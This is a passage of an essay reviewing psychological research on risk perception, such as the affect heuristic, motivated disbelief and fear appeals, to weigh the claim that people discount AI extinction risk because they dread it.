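In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), people's risk ratings partly followed the number of deaths they expected, but their dread ratings did not. The paper reanalysed ratings that 175 people had given in the late 1970s, using the averages for 84 products, technologies and activities. With several other characteristics held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in expected annual deaths went with an increase of 0.37 standard deviations in perceived risk. The same increase in expected deaths went with an increase of 0.05 standard deviations in dread, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

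Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people rated an item as less risky the more pleasure or economic benefit they thought it brought, even though the question was only about the risk of dying. They infer that people subtract benefits when they rate risk. If that is correct, someone who uses an AI system every day and likes it might rate AI as less risky than a neighbour does, even if both think extinction equally probable. Researchers who want to find out how probable people think extinction is therefore have to ask them for a probability.

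### Why averages can mislead about individuals

The level of analysis is a more serious problem, because it would remain even if dread scores measured only fear and risk ratings measured only probability. The core finding of the psychometric paradigm is about differences between hazards in their average ratings, whereas the denial claim is that people who are more frightened of a particular prospect believe in it less than other people do. Both can be true of the same data, as an invented example shows. Anna, Ben and Carla each rate three hazards for dread and for risk, from 1 to 7.

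| Person | Bicycles: dread | Bicycles: risk | Large dams: dread | Large dams: risk | Nuclear power: dread | Nuclear power: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find a correlation of 1 between dread and risk across the three hazards. But Anna, who feels the most dread about every hazard, rates each one as less risky than the other two people do, and Carla, who feels the least dread, gives the highest risk ratings. Among the three people's ratings of nuclear power, the correlation between dread and risk is −1.

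Anna's own ratings also rise from bicycles to nuclear power, so a researcher who interviewed only her would see dread and risk going up together. Fear could still be lowering her risk ratings. She might have given nuclear power a 7, as Carla did, if it had frightened her less. Ratings collected on a single occasion cannot show how a less frightened Anna would have answered.

Marris and colleagues suspect that early interpretations of the psychometric studies committed the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from averages. In their own data, issues that people rated as more unfair on average were also rated as more unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78, but among individuals the two ratings were significantly related for only 4 of the 13 issues. The average number of injuries people expected from an issue was also very strongly related to the average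 rating of how well those exposed understood the risk, but this relation did not hold among individuals for any of the issues.

Marris and colleagues found that, among individuals, dread was significantly correlated with perceived risk for most of the issues, whichever of their five questions they used to define risk. Their nine characteristics together explained at least 14% of the differences between people for every issue except war, and as much as 50% for one question, how unacceptable people found damage to the ozone layer. In an earlier American study by Gardner and Gould, four characteristics, including dread, explained the least for nuclear weapons (14%) and the most for handguns (46%). War and nuclear weapons are the closest things to human extinction on either list, and the usual characteristics were least able to explain why people disagreed about them, although two results are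 limited evidence.

### What defenders of the method reply

Critics commonly blame averaging for the gap between the high figures from averaged ratings and the low figures from individual ones. Defenders answer that this comparison changes two things at once. The original studies used averaged ratings to explain why hazards differ, while the critics' studies used individual ratings to explain why people differ. To separate the two changes, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, had 30 people from Pennsylvania rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 characteristics and analysed the same ratings in four ways. The table shows how much of the variation in overall risk ratings the characteristics explained in each analysis.

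| Ratings used | Why hazards differ | Why people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 81% | 66% |
| Not averaged | 62% | 48% |

The traditional method corresponds to the 81% and the critics' method to the 48%. Averaging accounts for a little over half of the 33-point difference, and the change of question accounts for the rest. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and characteristics. They again found that the two changes reduced the explained share by similar amounts.

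These studies show that the psychometric paradigm's results are not just a product of averaging. When each person's ratings were analysed separately, the characteristics explained on average 62% of the variation in how risky that person rated different hazards. But the figure relevant to the denial claim is 48%, which is unusually high. Willis and colleagues report 20–29% for earlier studies of the same kind, and suggest that their own well-educated participants may have answered more consistently than most. Their 17 characteristics covered ecological damage, effects on the look and smell of a place, and how well scientists understand the hazard, but did not include dread, so the study provides evidence about the effects of averaging but not about fear.

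Defenders also say that averages suit the purpose they were designed for. A regulator who wants to know which hazards most worry the public needs to compare hazards, and differences between citizens mostly get in the way of that comparison. This seems correct, and it explains why the method has lasted. But averages don't help explain why one citizen believes in a danger and another does not.

The most direct reply to the denial claim is that dread still predicts risk ratings among individuals, though less strongly. For nuclear power, the correlation was 0.24 among ordinary lay people and 0.44 in the more divided sample that Gardner and colleagues recruited. *Participant-focused analysis* suggests that the classic model may account for differences among people as well as among hazards.

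Both correlations are positive. They should be negative if fear usually led people to play down a risk. The correlation is negative for Anna, Ben and Carla, so the invented table shows something that could happen, not what researchers normally find. But the real correlations are low enough to allow many exceptions. If both ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.24 means that when two people differ about nuclear power, the one who dreads it more also rates it as riskier about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, this rises to about 65%. In the remaining pairs, the person who gives the higher dread rating sees less risk. Some of those people might be in denial, but others may know more about reactors, care less about the environment or have answered carelessly.

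People therefore do not generally seem to dismiss the hazards they dread, and anyone who says that people disbelieve a prospect merely because it is dreadful has to explain why they did not dismiss the dangers of nuclear power. The ratings cannot show whether a particular person's fear has raised, lowered or had no effect on their estimate of the probability of a disaster. A correlation of 0.24 could arise because fear makes danger seem likelier, because danger that seems likely causes fear, or because dislike of the technology produces both. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change how people feel and then check whether their judgments change.

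## The affect heuristic and how feelings change judged risk

For *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper-style report of a tragic death and then asked them to estimate how many people die each year from a range of causes. The sad report raised the estimates for many causes, and the similarity between the report and the cause made no difference. Johnson and Tversky had expected a report of a death from leukaemia, for example, to affect estimates for cancer more than estimates for fires. A happy report lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

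A report of one death in a fire contains almost no information about how many people die of leukaemia, so the readers' estimates probably rose because of their mood. This counts somewhat against the denial claim, since people who felt worse thought death was more common. But sadness over a newspaper story is much milder than terror, and the participants were estimating deaths among strangers, so they had little reason to wish for a low figure.

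Psychologists now commonly distinguish two ways of responding to danger. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) calls them risk as analysis, in which people reason about a danger, and risk as feelings, in which they react to it quickly and intuitively. When the two disagree, feelings often determine what people do. A passenger who knows that flying is very safe may still be frightened enough to take the train next time, even though his estimate of the chance of a crash has not changed.

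The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by how they feel about it. "Affect" here means a feeling that something is good or bad, which can be too faint to count as an emotion. According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), people's mental images of things carry positive and negative feelings, which people consult when making a judgment. Someone asked how risky pesticides are could try to recall what they know about poisoning, cancer and exposure, but it is much easier to notice that pesticides seem nasty and rate them as high risk.

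### One feeling and two judgments

Researchers proposed the affect heuristic to explain why people who see more benefit in something tend to see less risk in it. If anything, actual risks and benefits should go together, because people ban or abandon activities that are very dangerous and do little good. The dangerous things that remain in use, such as surgery and cars, are mostly useful.

The inverse relation between judged risk and benefit can be very strong. Skagerlund and colleagues asked 602 Swedish adults to rate 64 activities, from skydiving and vaccination to buying stocks and playing chess. When the same people rated both risk and benefit, the average ratings across activities had a correlation of −0.85. The correlation was −0.86 when separate groups rated risk and benefit, so the pattern does not seem to come from people comparing their two answers. Within a single person's ratings,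 the correlation averaged −0.50, which is weaker but still substantial.

The pattern makes sense if both ratings come from one overall feeling. A person who likes vaccines, for example, will rate their benefits as high and their risks as low. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported evidence for this in 1994. As Finucane and colleagues summarise it, people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

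Gregory and Mendelsohn's explanation was that people subtract benefits when they rate risk, which they could do by calm reasoning. Alhakami and Slovic's study could not rule this out, so Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test the role of feeling more directly.

### Judging in a hurry

Finucane and colleagues based their first experiment on the idea that people rely more on their feelings when they lack time to think. If feelings produce the negative link between risk and benefit, hurrying people should strengthen it. The experiment had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items on a computer. Twenty-eight of the students had to answer within 5.2 seconds, timed by an on-screen clock, and the other 26 had no time limit.

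For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The correlation between perceived benefit and risk averaged −0.37 among students under time pressure and −0.12 among the others. It was significantly negative for 13 of the 23 items under time pressure but for only two without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it. For nuclear power plants, it was −0.07 without time pressure and −0.30 with it, though neither was significant.

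The result fits the affect heuristic, but it is fragile. The groups were small, and the hurried students were only about one second faster per item, taking about 101 seconds to rate the risks of all 23 items while the others took about 127. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference that was only borderline significant. Time pressure could also make people reason more crudely without making them more emotional.

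Skagerlund and colleagues studied the same question by comparing people who differ in how much they tend to reflect. They found that the link between risk and benefit was related mainly to cognitive reflection, the ability to notice that an intuitive answer is wrong and correct it. They had expected the link to be weaker in reflective people because such people can override their gut feelings. The finding supports the view that the link comes from quick judgment, although a quick judgment need not be emotional.

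### Nuclear power described well and badly

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change how people felt about a technology by telling them about only its risks or only its benefits. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. The texts each student read all described the technologies in the same way, as high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit.

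The favourable text about the risk of nuclear power said that the industry had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant, and that even the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text didn't mention benefits. According to the affect heuristic, the text made them like nuclear power more, and this feeling led them to rate its benefits higher.

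The unfavourable text had the opposite effect. Students read about radioactive waste that would need guarding for thousands of years, and about plants that can "fail in ways that are both hard to predict and impossible to control". Their ratings of the benefits went down, even though nuclear power would produce the same amount of electricity whichever text was right about its safety.

Individual responses varied widely around these averages. Across the three technologies, only half of the attempts to change a rating moved it in the intended direction. When an attempt succeeded, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. The affect heuristic therefore describes a tendency across many people and poorly predicts how any one reader will respond.

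Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The table shows the average change in the rating that the text did not mention, across all three technologies.

| What people read | Predicted change | Change found, in points on a ten-point scale |
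|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Lower benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Higher benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Lower risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Higher risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up well. The exception was the text describing low benefits, which convinced people that the technologies were less useful but did not lead them to rate the technologies as riskier. The original experiment had shown signs of the same failure for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendic and colleagues suggest that hearing that something is not very useful may not make people feel much, or that people may know that useless things are seldom allowed to be dangerous.

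The replication makes it very likely that the effect is real, but it does not show that feelings cause the effect. Neither team measured whether the texts changed people's feelings and whether those feelings then changed the second rating. Efendic and colleagues say that reasoning could still explain the result. For example, a reader who learns that nuclear plants are safe might reasonably infer that the industry is competent and so probably produces cheap and reliable electricity. Some people may also take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two ratings would be opposite answers to almost the same question.

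### Feelings compared with remembered cases

The availability heuristic, or judging by remembered examples, is a rival explanation of why people overestimate some dangers. It is hard to separate from the affect heuristic because frightening events are often memorable. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested the two against each other in *How Do People Judge Risks*. They asked 33 students in Basel to compare all 276 possible pairs of 24 cancers and say which cancer in each pair kills more people in Switzerland each year. The students also reported how many deaths from each cancer they knew of in their social circle, and rated each cancer on the characteristics that make up the dread factor.

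The researchers then looked at pairs of cancers for which both memory and dread predicted an answer. A rule that picked the cancer with more remembered deaths matched the students' choices 74% of the time, while one that picked the more dreaded cancer matched them 54% of the time, little better than chance. But when the researchers asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer, the two rules did about equally well, with 60% for memory and 62% for dread.

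In a further study, 85 students compared causes of death from a list of 41, including floods, homicide and heart disease. When they chose which cause killed more people, memory again predicted their choices better than dread, by 82% to 77%. When they chose which cause carried "a higher risk of dying from it", the difference between memory (79%) and dread (77%) was not statistically significant. Dread therefore seems to matter less when people think about numbers of deaths than when they judge risk in a looser sense. If the same is true of extinction from AI, people's feelings may affect their answer to "how risky is AI?" more than their answer to "what is the probability that AI kills everyone?"

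Pachur and colleagues measured what their students already felt and remembered, so they could not show that these feelings or memories caused the students' judgments. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to change both. 143 Americans estimated how many people die each year from each of 11 causes, such as stomach cancer, car accidents and homicide. Before each estimate, they had to write down either two or eight deaths from that cause among people they knew of. For about half the causes, they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as a photograph of a car crash.

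When people had to think of eight deaths, their median estimate of the annual toll was 30,000, compared with 25,000 when they had to think of two. The pictures had no significant effect, but they also barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average feeling was 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. Reading the words "stomach cancer" was apparently unpleasant enough already, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a strong change in feeling would do.

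Efendić also found signs that memory and feeling work together. People asked to recall more deaths remembered slightly more, those who remembered more felt worse, and those who felt worse gave higher estimates. If this is right, remembered cases raise judged risk partly by making people feel worse about the risk. But the evidence for the whole chain was only just statistically significant, and Efendić says it needs to be confirmed. In more than 60% of cases people could not think of a single death, so asking for eight may have partly hinted that such deaths are common.

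### Fear, anger and other bad feelings

In its simplest form, the affect heuristic treats all bad feelings alike. The denial claim is specifically about fear, so it matters whether fear affects judgment in the same way as, say, anger does. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) argued that the two have opposite effects. Frightened people feel that the situation is uncertain and out of their control, whereas angry people tend to feel certain of what has happened and able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these attitudes over to other judgments, so that fear makes the future seem more dangerous and anger makes it seem less so.

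Lerner and Keltner's studies supported this. In their largest study of people's usual emotions, 601 participants estimated how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience various good and bad events. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic and resembled happy people more than fearful ones. Lerner and Keltner found the same difference when they induced fear or anger in an experiment.

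Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three studies that had measured usual emotions in a Registered Report with 780 Americans. Participants rated how likely 23 events, including a heart attack, cancer, a stolen car and a doubled income, were to happen to them compared with others like them, from −4 (very much less likely) to 4 (very much more likely). The researchers reversed the scale for bad events, so a higher number always means more optimism. The table shows how much optimism changed with each extra point on one emotion's scale, with the other two emotions held constant.

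| Events | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Good events | −0.19 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Bad events | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.28 |

The top row shows opposite results for fear and anger, but only because of the good events. Angry people were more optimistic than others about becoming rich or famous, but they were more pessimistic about cancer and car accidents, as fearful people were. For bad events, the simpler theory that bad feelings produce gloomy judgments fit the results better than Lerner and Keltner's theory.

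In every row, more fearful participants were more pessimistic, and they gave themselves worse odds of avoiding cancer. This is the most relevant result for the denial claim, because they should have given themselves better odds if frightened people generally protected themselves by deciding that terrible things would not happen to them. However, the study measured how fearful people usually are, not how much each event frightened them, and it cannot show that fear caused the pessimism.

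In an experiment after the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers made some members of a representative sample of 973 Americans feel fear and others feel anger. Fear raised their estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, while anger lowered their estimates and led them to plan fewer. The results for fear match those of Lu and colleagues, but the results for anger conflict with their findings on bad events, possibly because anger at terrorists differs from being an irritable person.

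### Strong feelings about small probabilities

Fear can also change how people respond to a probability they already know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for cases where people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The best-known demonstration comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine facing some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock and say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people answered the same question about a chance of losing $20.

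| Outcome | Median price to avoid a 1% chance | Median price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

To avoid losing $20, people would pay close to the average loss, which is 20 cents at a 1% chance and $19.80 at a 99% chance. But they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that people react to an image of the shock, which is just as unpleasant at 1% as at 99%. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, a paper about self-driving cars, describes such judgments as insensitive to probability, which is slightly too strong because the price of avoiding the shock rose by over 40%.

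The participants were told the probability of a shock and had no reason to doubt it, so the experiment cannot show that fear makes unlikely disasters seem likely, though it is sometimes taken to. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock still believes that the chance is 1%. Probability neglect therefore predicts that people who believe there is even a small chance of human extinction will care about it a great deal, and may not care much more if the figure rises from 1% to 10%. It does not predict how likely they will think extinction is.

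An experiment on the word "nuclear" has a similar problem. For *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues asked Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would reduce carbon emissions. Some people saw the names of the technologies, and others saw information about the same technologies without the names. The researchers estimated that dread led people to choose about 40% less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

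This is strong evidence that a name can change a decision when the stated facts stay the same. But the word "nuclear" also reminds people of waste, weapons and Chernobyl, which the description may have left out, and they may distrust the safety figures. Some of the 40% could reflect these beliefs rather than a gut reaction. People were also choosing power stations, so they could have avoided nuclear power without thinking an accident was any more likely than the figures suggested.

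### Why people may doubt the dangers of what they like

The affect heuristic applies equally to things people like and things they dislike, though it is usually illustrated with things they dislike. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, people who read only about the benefits of a technology lowered their rating of its risks by 0.62 points on average. They had read nothing frightening, so they had no new fear to suppress.

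The same could happen with AI. Suppose a teacher plans her lessons with a chatbot every evening, finds it patient and helpful, and has saved hours of work. She then hears that AI might kill everyone and thinks this is far-fetched. Someone who makes the denial claim would say she can't face the thought of dying. But if she is relying on the affect heuristic, she may never have been frightened, because she feels good about AI and so it doesn't seem dangerous to her. A researcher who has loved working on AI for 20 years could doubt the danger for the same reason.

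The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the teacher is in denial, more vivid descriptions of extinction should make her more dismissive, and reassurance should make it easier for her to consider the arguments. If she is relying on her fondness for AI, learning something unpleasant about it should make it seem riskier, and hearing praise should make it seem safer. The experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives support the second set of predictions for those technologies. Participants were not asked about AI or extinction, and none had to think about their own death for long.

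Liking AI is no better a reason to think it safe than fearing it is to think it dangerous. How useful a chatbot is for planning lessons has little bearing on whether people could control a far more capable system. A debunking argument would therefore apply to someone who rated the risks as low because they liked chatbots, or as high because they disliked AI companies.

The heuristic's prediction is less clear when people like a technology but dread what it might do. With nuclear power, people feel bad about both the technology and the possible disaster, so both feelings make the risk seem higher. Our teacher likes her chatbot but is horrified by the idea of extinction. She will judge the risk to be low if she consults her feelings about AI, but may judge it to be high if she consults her feelings about everyone dying. Finucane and colleagues write that people draw on a pool of all the good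 and bad feelings they attach to something, but they do not say how people weigh those feelings when they conflict. The pleasant feelings may well have more influence on someone who uses AI every day and has thought about extinction once.

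## When fear lowers belief in a threat

In most of the experiments on affect, people who felt worse about something judged it to be more dangerous. But people could also believe less in a danger because believing in it is unpleasant, which is called motivated disbelief. The denial claim depends on this effect whenever the claim is about disbelief and not just avoidance or inaction. Economists have worked out when motivated disbelief should be strongest, and extinction from AI seems to meet every condition. Experiments show that the effect exists, but they support only part of the theory.

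### The costs and comforts of a belief

Suppose that Maria lives below an old dam, and that the evidence supports a probability p that it will burst in the next ten years. Without noticing it, she settles on a belief q, which may differ from p. Believing in the danger makes her anxious, and her anxiety is s·q·L, where L is how bad the flood would be and s is how heavily anxiety weighs on her. Being wrong costs her (k/2)(q − p)², where k is the cost of error. Because the difference is squared, a small error costs very little and a large one costs a lot. Her total cost is:

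s·q·L + (k/2)(q − p)²

If q rises slightly, anxiety goes up at the rate sL. The cost of error changes at the rate k(q − p), which is negative while q is below p, because Maria is moving closer to the evidence. The total is lowest where the two rates cancel out:

sL + k(q − p) = 0, so q = p − sL/k

The belief that suits Maria best is therefore sL/k lower than the evidence supports. If sL/k is larger than p, the formula gives a negative probability, so the best belief for her is q = 0, meaning that the dam cannot burst.

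Let p be 10%, L 100, s 0.2 and k 400. Then sL/k is 20/400, or 0.05, and Maria believes the chance is 5%. Her total cost is 1.5, with 1 from anxiety and 0.5 from error. The total would be 2 with either an accurate belief, where it all comes from anxiety, or a belief of zero, where it all comes from error. The table shows how her belief changes with the loss or the cost of error.

| Situation | L | k | Maria's belief when p is 10% |
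|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 400 | 5% |
| The flood would be twice as bad | 200 | 400 | 0% |
| Errors cost twice as much | 100 | 800 | 7.5% |
| Errors cost half as much | 100 | 200 | 0% |

The size of the reduction, in percentage points, does not depend on p. The same pressures that lower a 10% chance to 5% would lower a 50% chance only to 45%, so people can dismiss a small probability through wishful thinking much more easily than a large one.

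If Maria underestimates the danger, she may fail to move house or buy insurance. She may also find it hard to keep believing something that the evidence contradicts. Suppose that she cannot move, no insurer will cover her and nobody will listen to her complaints about the dam. Being right then has no practical benefit, and only the mental difficulty of contradicting the evidence keeps her belief close to it. Many people are in a similar position with extinction from AI. The loss would be as large as a loss can be, most individuals see nothing useful they could do about it, and the evidence is open to interpretation. The model implies that such people would believe in the threat far less than the evidence warrants, which is the best theoretical case for the denial claim.

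Maria's model is similar to the one in Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), but simpler. They assume that people get pleasure from expecting good things, that optimism leads them to make worse decisions, and that their beliefs balance the two to give them the highest average well-being over their lives. A little optimism is nearly always worth having in this model, because the comfort grows in proportion to the bias while the harm from worse decisions at first grows much more slowly. If Maria lowers her belief from 10% to 9%, for example, her anxiety falls by 0.2 and the error makes her only 0.02 worse off. Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that beliefs should be least rational when mistakes do little harm and comfort is worth a lot. In their model, people can even believe that a possible event is impossible.

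They applied the model to investors and savers, who mostly hope for gains. An older model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, which they cite as a forerunner, is closer to the denial claim. In it, workers in a dangerous industry play down the hazards to feel less afraid, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

Maria could also feel better by not thinking about the dam. If she rarely thinks about it, it causes her little anxiety, so she gains little by changing her belief. Someone who refuses to discuss extinction may therefore have no need to deny it. The model also assumes that halving the probability halves the anxiety, which is doubtful given the evidence on probability neglect. If a 5% chance of a flood frightens Maria almost as much as a 10% chance, she gets almost no relief unless she dismisses the idea completely. In that case, fear should produce flat dismissal in some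 people and no bias in others, rather than a slightly lower estimate in everyone.

### Electric shocks and wishful guesses

Psychologists and economists long had trouble finding this kind of wishful thinking in the laboratory. A 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want but do not rate them as more probable. Most of the economic experiments had offered prizes. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether threats would have more effect.

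In the first experiment, 60 people came to a laboratory in Amsterdam. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt could bring an electric shock. When that tilt appeared, they had a one in three chance of receiving a shock within about eight seconds. The researchers had adjusted the shock for each person until they rated its pain between 7 and 9 out of 10. Participants could win €1 or €20 for accuracy, and their answers had no effect on the shocks, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

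Participants identified the safe tilt correctly 72.3% of the time and the dangerous tilt 68.6% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by the gap between these figures, because a person who prefers to see the safe tilt will identify it correctly more often than the dangerous one. They also found a gap in three further experiments, conducted online, in which the threat was losing money.

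| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Judge one tilted patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Losing money | Judge one tilted patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Losing money | Judge a series of eight patches | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Losing money | Say whether more dots are red or blue | 8.5 |

The average gap across all four experiments was 8.3 points. It does not seem to come from anxiety making people careless. If it did, they should have done clearly better in trials with no threat, but their accuracy in those trials fell between their accuracy for safe and for dangerous patterns. The gap also does not seem to come from a superstition that saying "safe" would prevent the loss. In a check at the end, 81% of participants correctly said that their answers did not affect the losses, and their gap was about as large as everyone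 else's.

These results are the best experimental evidence for motivated disbelief, because the researchers controlled the threat and measured what people believed had happened. But the effect on belief was modest. In the first experiment, people also reported their confidence in each answer, and on average they gave a 48.6% probability that they had just seen the dangerous tilt, when the true figure was 50%.

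The bias grew when the evidence was ambiguous. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the others, where it was not statistically significant. The other three experiments showed the same tendency. This fits the model, since people should find it easier to believe what they like when they have seen little that contradicts it.

Payments for accuracy, however, did not work as the model predicts. When the reward for a correct answer was raised by a factor of up to 200, people took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments their bias did not shrink. In the fourth, they had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. The larger reward reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed very little bias, while those who never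 counted were right 73% of the time and stayed biased whatever the reward.

The size of the loss made little difference either. In the second experiment, people stood to lose either 10 pence or £5 at a time. They said they were more anxious about losing £5, but they were not significantly more biased. Engelmann and colleagues had started from a formal model almost the same as Maria's, but proposed a different one after these results. In the new model, people can deceive themselves without any downside up to a limit that depends on the quality of the evidence, so they do not weigh the comfort of a belief against its downsides.

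This weakens the theoretical case for the denial claim, which relied on extinction being the worst possible loss and on people gaining nothing by judging it correctly. If neither matters much, people may be no more biased about extinction than about losing a small sum of money. But the stakes in the experiments were tiny compared with everyone dying, and the model could still be right about larger ones. The finding about ambiguity favours the denial claim, because the evidence about future AI systems is far more ambiguous than a tilted patch. It also suggests that people who want to be right about AI will become less biased only if they can find out more.

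A fifth experiment, with 600 people, supports the idea that a threat matters more than a prize. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, so both groups could expect to finish with the same amount. The group facing losses reported more anxiety and showed a gap of about 14 points in the wishful direction, while the group hoping for gains showed a gap of about 5 points in the pessimistic direction.

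Most people showed some wishful thinking, but others were more likely to see the dangerous pattern, and these tendencies were fairly stable during an experiment. People who reported more anxiety about losing money were somewhat more wishful, although the relationship was weak. This goes against Lu and colleagues' finding that people with a fearful temperament expect bad things to happen to them. Anxiety about a particular loss may affect people differently from a fearful temperament, or the effect may depend on the type of judgment. In these experiments, people were deciding what they had just seen, and worrying could not help them avoid the shock.

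### Unwelcome news about health

Older experiments used threats that lasted longer than eight seconds. In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda reported a study in which students read an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Consumption made no such difference among men, to whom the claimed danger did not apply. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

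The last result matters for the denial claim because it suggests people resist bad news more when it is worse. But heavy coffee drinkers may have had other reasons for doubt. They had drunk coffee for years and felt fine, and they might already have heard and rejected similar warnings. In 1992, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken addressed part of this problem by matching people on their prior beliefs about the threat. Those for whom the threat was personally relevant still believed in it less after reading about it. Allen and Witte (2004) summarise the study in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, writing that people examined the frightening information critically but not the reassuring information, and that those at risk did this far more.

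Liberman and Chaiken found no sign that people had protected themselves by paying less attention. These readers had read the threatening passages and looked for faults in them, which is disbelief rather than avoidance. Someone who finds twelve objections to a long argument about AI could be doing the same thing, but the objections could also be good. The experiments can identify a bias only by comparing groups of people who read the same text, so they cannot show whether a particular reader's criticisms are sincere or correct.

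In another 1992 study, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, while others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who seemed to be getting bad news waited longer before accepting that the test had finished and were more likely to test themselves again.

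This could be partly sensible, because a healthy student has reason to be surprised by a bad result, and it is reasonable to check surprising results more carefully. The experiment most clearly shows that people demand more evidence before they accept bad news, though they may still accept it if the evidence keeps coming. If the same is true of AI, fear would delay people's acceptance of a real danger while the evidence remained disputable, but more conclusive evidence could still persuade them.

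Darrin Lehman and Shelley Taylor studied earthquakes, a threat closer to extinction in one respect, because they can kill many people at once and nobody can prevent them. For a 1987 paper, they surveyed students in southern California, where experts expected a major earthquake within a few decades. Some lived in university buildings that would probably withstand one, and others lived in seismically unsafe ones. Those in unsafe buildings were more likely to play down the seriousness of the threat or to doubt the experts' predictions. Few students in either group had done much to prepare.

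This study is probably the closest real-world parallel to the denial claim. The students at greater risk believed in the danger less, the reverse of what a simple theory of dread would predict. But the researchers did not assign students to buildings, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students who were relaxed about earthquakes might have been more willing to accept or keep a room in an unsafe building. Students in those buildings might also have reasoned that the university would not have housed them there if the danger were serious, which would be a mistaken belief about the university, not a response to fear. The lack of preparation is even weaker evidence of denial, because it was also common among students in the safe buildings.

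In all of these studies, the threat was personal, and accepting it would have meant considering an unwelcome change, which was giving up coffee for the women and moving out for the students. They might have disbelieved the threat to avoid that change as much as to avoid fear. With extinction from AI, people who work in AI are the most likely to have a similar practical motive for disbelief. Extinction also threatens everybody, so there is no obvious unthreatened comparison group like the men in Kunda's study.

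### Whether frightening messages backfire

Health campaigners have argued since the 1950s about whether frightening people makes them ignore a warning. A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. An example is a film about lung cancer that urges viewers to stop smoking. Early theorists thought that moderate fear would persuade people and that extreme fear would drive them to avoid or belittle the message. If they were right, a warning that everyone will die should be among the least effective messages.

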